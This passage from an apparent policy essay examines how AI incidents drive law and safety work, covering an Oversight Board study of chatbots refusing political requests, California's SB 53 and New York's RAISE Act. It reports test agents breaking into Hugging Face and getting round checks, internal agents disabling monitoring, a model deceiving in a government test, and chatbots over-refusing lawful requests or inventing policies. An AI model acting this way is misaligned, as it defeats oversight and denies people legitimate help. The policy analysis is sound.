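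This weakens one of the study's most widely quoted conclusions. The Oversight Board warns that models might be less willing to help people in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. The flyer requests didn't test this, though it may be true. A researcher could test it by repeating the requests with the protest in Brisbane. If most of the refusals disappeared, the models would be overprotecting people in dangerous places more than applying foreign law abroad. Overprotection is still a fault, since a Thai dissident can judge the risk better than a language model. It is also harder to explain the refusals to write limericks this way, because the limericks mention no protest.

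**Company policy** is another possible explanation. The developers tell users not to break local laws, and training a model to follow that rule could make it overcautious about laws that don't apply. DeepSeek also has to follow China's content rules, which could explain the praise for Beijing but not DeepSeek-V3's refusal to criticise the Saudi government, or why two American models refused about as often as DeepSeek's.

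The study offers little evidence that the refusals stem from developers' fear of a ban after the incidents of the past few years. Turkey had the lowest refusal rate of the five restrictive jurisdictions, even though its courts had been blocking Grok's posts since 2025. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick about Turkey's leaders that the researchers requested. The sample did not include India, where a minister had threatened Google over Gemini's answer about Modi.

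This doesn't rule out such fear, because the Board's test bypassed system prompts and output filters. A frightened company might add a line to its chatbot's prompt or tighten a filter. The test would also have missed a change like the one at America.gov, if that chatbot started refusing political questions because someone edited its prompt.

The Board says it can't separate these causes and suspects that several operate at once. In the commentary *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor adds that poor checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. So the study supports the claim that some models refuse unevenly, but not that past incidents caused this.

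### How to find out whether incidents matter

The most direct evidence would come from asking chatbots the same questions before and after an incident. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, which asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records the refusals. In August 2025 it detected a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of text related to Israel. In early September GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion pills, around when Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute the pills by post. OpenAI had not announced either change.

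The timing alone doesn't prove that the Texas bill had any effect, because a developer may change its model for many reasons at once. A better test would add a comparison group. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests for criticism of Turkey's leaders before a court order and 25% afterwards. If its refusals about similar countries rose from 10% to 22% over the same period, the order explains at most about three points of the 15-point increase.

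Nobody seems to have run this test around the July 2025 order in Turkey. Anyone with the weights of a Llama or DeepSeek model from before that date can still test it, since downloaded weights don't change. For closed models, researchers depend on the developer to keep old versions available.

A disclosed government request would be even stronger evidence, because it would show what an official asked for and what the company did. Such requests now tend to become public through the press. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with an Emirati company on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates, possibly with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

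On the same day, OpenAI wrote in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that localisation may change the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". It also promised that when ChatGPT leaves something out for legal reasons, the response will state what kind of information is missing and why. A chatbot that favours a monarchy's political views would be hard to reconcile with the promise about facts, but OpenAI's commitment covers products it offers directly to consumers and may not extend to a version built for a government.

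#### What the Board wants companies to disclose

The Oversight Board recommends that every developer explain publicly how it responds to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to after release. It also wants developers to publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law, and to tell business customers about the restrictions in a model they build on. It says users should get a specific notice when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer. Social networks already do some of this. Meta, Google and X publish information about government requests to remove content, and since 2024 Meta has told users when it removed their posts at a government's request.

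Publishing requests would expose direct pressure, but not a company that restricts its model in advance because it fears a block, since no official has asked it for anything. A company can add an accurate notice to a filter it built for a particular law, but it may not know when a model has learned from its training data to refuse. If it lets the model write the notice, users may get more invented policies like Claude Sonnet 4's. For these learned refusals, regular testing would be more useful than a notice.

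The Board can make binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms but has no formal power over the AI companies, as Engadget points out in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026). It also has an interest in the subject because it has been seeking a role in overseeing AI. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no part in the study, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed one of the wider gaps between the two groups.

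Meta declined to comment when Osmonbekov asked about the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Anthropic and OpenAI also did not respond to the Associated Press about the *Nature* study.

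## Do incidents steer law and safety work towards the right problems?

Most of the measures in these cases began with a scandal. A government could instead wait for thorough research, or make rules for harms that haven't happened yet. Acting on incidents has advantages over both, but it also leads officials to focus on whatever is most embarrassing, sometimes to the officials themselves.

### What incidents are good for

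An incident can expose a fault that a developer's own checks missed. OpenAI thought it had cut its test agents off from the internet until they broke into Hugging Face. According to Xinhua, the company then set up more isolated test environments, tightened the limits on internet access and added monitoring. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also asked for a tougher version of this state law on advanced AI, which it had previously opposed.

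Incidents also give officials public support for acting. Parliaments rarely act on a forecast that people might misuse an image tool, but a few weeks of Grok's images led to an EU ban that was in force within a year.

Incidents also make neglecting safety expensive. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. SpaceX later reported legal risks of more than €460 million, and a safety team ten times the size would have cost a small fraction of that.

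### What headlines leave out

The main objection is that the most shocking incidents get the most public attention, and shock is a poor guide to severity. Mengesha and colleagues point out that databases built from news reports over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harm.

Their example is self-harm. They estimated in how many conversations American users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They started from OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and assumed that other companies' chatbots resemble ChatGPT.

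| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Of these, with a harmful or inadequate answer | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share with such an answer | 60% | 33% |
| People harmed, in news reports collected by the OECD's monitor | 1 | 4 |

On these estimates, each conversation became safer, but the total number of bad answers grew because far more people were using chatbots. Someone who followed only the news would conclude that chatbots had become four times as dangerous. The estimates are rough, and the researchers' own model gives only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell. Still, a legislator would want to know both trends, and neither is visible in the cases that reached the newspapers.

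Critics also argue that companies train their models to avoid embarrassment. Refusing is the easiest way to prevent a bad screenshot, and Google did stop Gemini from answering many political questions. But there is still little evidence that incidents have made models refuse more, since the Oversight Board couldn't trace the uneven refusals it found to any cause. Hasty rules are a smaller problem, as in India, where the ministry withdrew its permission requirement after two weeks, having lost some credibility and worried startups.

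The most serious objection is that officials can cite safety to protect themselves. Turkish courts cited national security when they hid Grok's posts about a deputy minister's relative and about fake diplomas. A developer can only "fix" such an incident by making its chatbot less informative.

A defender of acting on incidents can correctly reply that the chatbot didn't create the problem, since Turkish courts hide newspaper articles for the same reasons. But that doesn't help a developer decide which complaints justify changing its model. The two sides also have different incidents in mind. The case for acting is based mostly on break-ins and sexualised images, where the victims were outsiders, while the case against looks strongest when the injured party is a politician whose own government decides how to respond.

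### A simulation of an overloaded regulator

Even an honest regulator can't investigate everything. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates an agency that can handle only half the work it receives. Each month, the agency gets an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts.

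Each simulated report has a cost to investigate, a potential damage and an "accessibility" between 0 and 1, which represents how easily people could run into the fault or exploit it. The agency can compute a priority score:

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × damage)

An obscure fault with accessibility 0.3 and damage 1,000 scores about 5.7, so it takes priority over a common fault with accessibility 0.7 and damage 100, which scores about 4.3. The logarithm keeps a few extreme cases from dominating the scores.

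The researchers compared four ways of choosing which reports to handle, running each 100 times over 15 simulated months.

| How the agency chooses | Average potential damage per handled report | Average cost per handled report |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 |
| At random | 205 | 8.2 |
| Highest priority | 559 | 11.2 |
| High priority, with extra weight for variety | 458 | 9.7 |

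An agency that selects for damage predictably ends up with damaging cases. The study's feedback loop is more interesting. Each group of reporters has an incentive to report, which rises if the agency handles more of its reports than the group expected and falls if it handles fewer. Suppose users expect the agency to handle half their reports, it handles a fifth, and the speed of adjustment is 0.1. Their incentive drops by 3% that month (0.1 × the gap of 0.3). Meanwhile, the kinds of fault the agency deals with become rarer, and those it neglects become more common again.

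Over time, experts had more incentive to report problems and ordinary users had less. Security and alignment faults declined, but problems with content moderation and user experience returned. An agency relying on such reports would see fewer complaints about moderation and might wrongly conclude that it had improved.

The researchers wrote this loop into the model, so the simulation can't show that it exists. They also assumed that experts report more serious risks and that ordinary users never report security faults. Cebrian and colleagues tried two of the four methods on real data, 152,296 ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. But they derived damage and cost from a toxicity score and accessibility from the length of the conversation, and neither the score nor the length shows what happened to anyone. The data also couldn't test the feedback loop, because the conversations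 had already taken place and nobody could be discouraged from reporting them.

The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how governments behave. None of its four methods resembles choosing cases by publicity, which is closer to what happened with Grok and Gemini. If people respond to being ignored as the researchers assume, campaigners would learn to bring famous victims and clear screenshots to an agency that chooses cases this way, and people with less newsworthy complaints would give up. A data protection authority could check this by comparing the complaints it received before and after a well-known decision.

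### Why waiting for proof also favours some risks

One response to hasty rules is to demand solid evidence before making them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is lopsided.

Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched it but, according to the paper, never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also hard to detect. Researchers can easily find and count a model's openly hateful statements, but the model may also associate some groups with worse traits in ways that are much harder to find. Researchers study the problems around them, so they know less about how AI treats caste in India than about how it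 treats race in the West. There is also no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record made it easier for engineers to discount the warnings.

Most of this also applies when governments react to headlines. Whether a government waits for proof or reacts to scandals, it depends on harm that has already happened and that someone could see.

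Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because they produce the missing evidence.

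The paper lists 15 such goals. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess risks, pay for independent assessments, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. Governments would set up expert institutes and protect whistleblowers. Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions. In February 2025, the paper counted nine of these goals as fully adopted by the EU and one by the United States.

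The distinction is useful, but the paper underestimates the possible harms. It treats unnecessary paperwork as a negligible burden, which is probably right for a simple registration form. But India's permission requirement was also procedural, and it came close to a ban because nobody knew how to comply. The paper also responds to the worry that disclosed information will lead to further regulation, saying that the whole point is to inform such decisions. This is a good answer in a country with independent courts, but elsewhere a ministry could use the same files to find out how a chatbot's developer handles criticism of the president.

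### Did the EU need a new ban?

Michael McNamara, who helped steer the nudification ban through the European Parliament, presented it as protection that the existing rules lacked. The apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women", he said in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is the best approach when regulators haven't vigorously enforced the ones they have. She would rather the Commission stated clearly which services a platform must include in its risk reports, so that X could no longer leave out Grok.

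A new ban on AI tools that make fake nudes is less useful against X than against small websites that sell them. X already had a duty under the DSA to assess the risks of its service, and the Commission still hadn't decided the case by early December 2026. A second prohibition won't speed up that decision. But the DSA's risk duties apply only to very large platforms, so they don't cover small sites. Data protection law can reach such a site, as Italy's order against Clothoff showed, though a ban on the product is a more direct tool than a rule about personal data.

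The ban illustrates the critics' point about visible harm. The same law also postponed duties for AI used in areas listed in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself knows that something has happened to her, while a job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved. The Commission had proposed the delay before the scandal over Grok's images, so the images didn't cause it, but there was no comparable scandal about hiring software to stop it.

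### Reporting by law instead of by headline

Compulsory reporting would let officials learn of an incident before it becomes a scandal, or even if it never does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes California's SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later laws.

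The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

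- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaped its controllers.
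- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish only a yearly summary without names.

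New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. They must report when they reasonably believe one has occurred, whereas California's duty begins once it definitely has (City & State, 2025). The law also creates an enforcement office funded by fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal note, explains that legislators aligned some key definitions with California's. The shorter deadline does not apply to events that neither law counts as incidents.

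#### Which cases would these laws have caught?

Almost none, on a plain reading of California's text and leaving aside when each law took effect.

| Case | Would the developer have had to report it? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's leak of chat titles | No |
| Gemini on Modi, Grok on Erdogan and Tusk | No |
| Grok's denial of the gas chambers | No |
| Grok's sexualised images | No |
| Adam Raine's death | Probably not: the allegation is bad advice, not loss of control |
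| The break-in at Hugging Face | No, according to a California official |
| Mythos 5 in the British government's test | Probably not: the deception was aimed at an outsider |

Some of these gaps are sensible, since a rude post doesn't need an emergency report. The gap is harder to defend in the Hugging Face case. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The attack arguably fits the fourth kind of event, because the agents tried to get round a check they believed OpenAI was running, in a test designed to provoke hacking and not deception. But the state would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

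State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that the rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener now thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. Casper and colleagues had cited that veto as an example of asking for evidence that only regulation would produce.

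A later event fits the law's wording more closely. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were at work inside the company, so the exception for tests may not apply. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because any such report is confidential.

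California could close much of this gap by adding a duty to report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer, whatever the damage. That would cover the Hugging Face attack and, if the models involved are large enough to fall under the law, the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July. Officials could also learn from the resulting record of near misses, which are more common than catastrophes and much less harmful.

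#### Who checks the reports?

A reporting duty works only if the company notices the incident and reports it honestly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Reporting duties are an alternative to reacting to headlines, but this means they still partly depend on press coverage. At least one alleged violation has already come to light through outsiders. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control.

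Audits are meant to solve this. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final text doesn't. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws.

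An auditor who inspected how OpenAI isolated and monitored its test agents might have found the weakness before July 2026. But an auditor who only checks that a company follows its own safety plan will miss anything the plan leaves out, and a plan about catastrophes need not cover bikini pictures or a teenager's long conversations at night. For those harms, regulators need other tools, such as the DSA's risk reports and regular surveys like those Mengesha and colleagues tried to assemble.

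### How to tell a useful response from a distorted one

Officials should give priority to the most severe incidents, judged by how many people the system harmed and how badly, including people who never reached the news. They should also consider what else the same staff could be working on. These criteria clearly justify work on sexualised images of thousands of children, but not on crude posts about a prime minister, who has a press office and a large audience of his own.

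The measure should also address the cause of the harm. Turkey's order against fifty posts did not, because it left the model unchanged. The EU's nudification ban does better because it requires providers to show that their safeguards make such images less likely.

Somebody should check the evidence before the measure becomes permanent. For a chatbot, this means running the same prompts repeatedly, before and after the fix, and comparing the answers with those about similar people or countries. Nobody seems to have done this before India made its charge against Gemini, although the journalist's comparison of three leaders would have been a good start.

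The last criterion is the harm to lawful speech, which officials tend to overlook because people don't complain about answers they never saw. A regulator can estimate this harm by comparing how often a model refuses legitimate questions before and after the new rule. It should be especially suspicious when the person who wants an answer removed also has the power to remove it. In such cases, an independent court should decide and publish its reasons.

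These criteria can conflict, especially when checking takes time. Indonesia would have been wrong to wait for a careful study in January 2026, while Grok was publicly posting images that digitally undressed people. A short block with a fixed end date and a published test for lifting it would have let the ministry act first and check afterwards.
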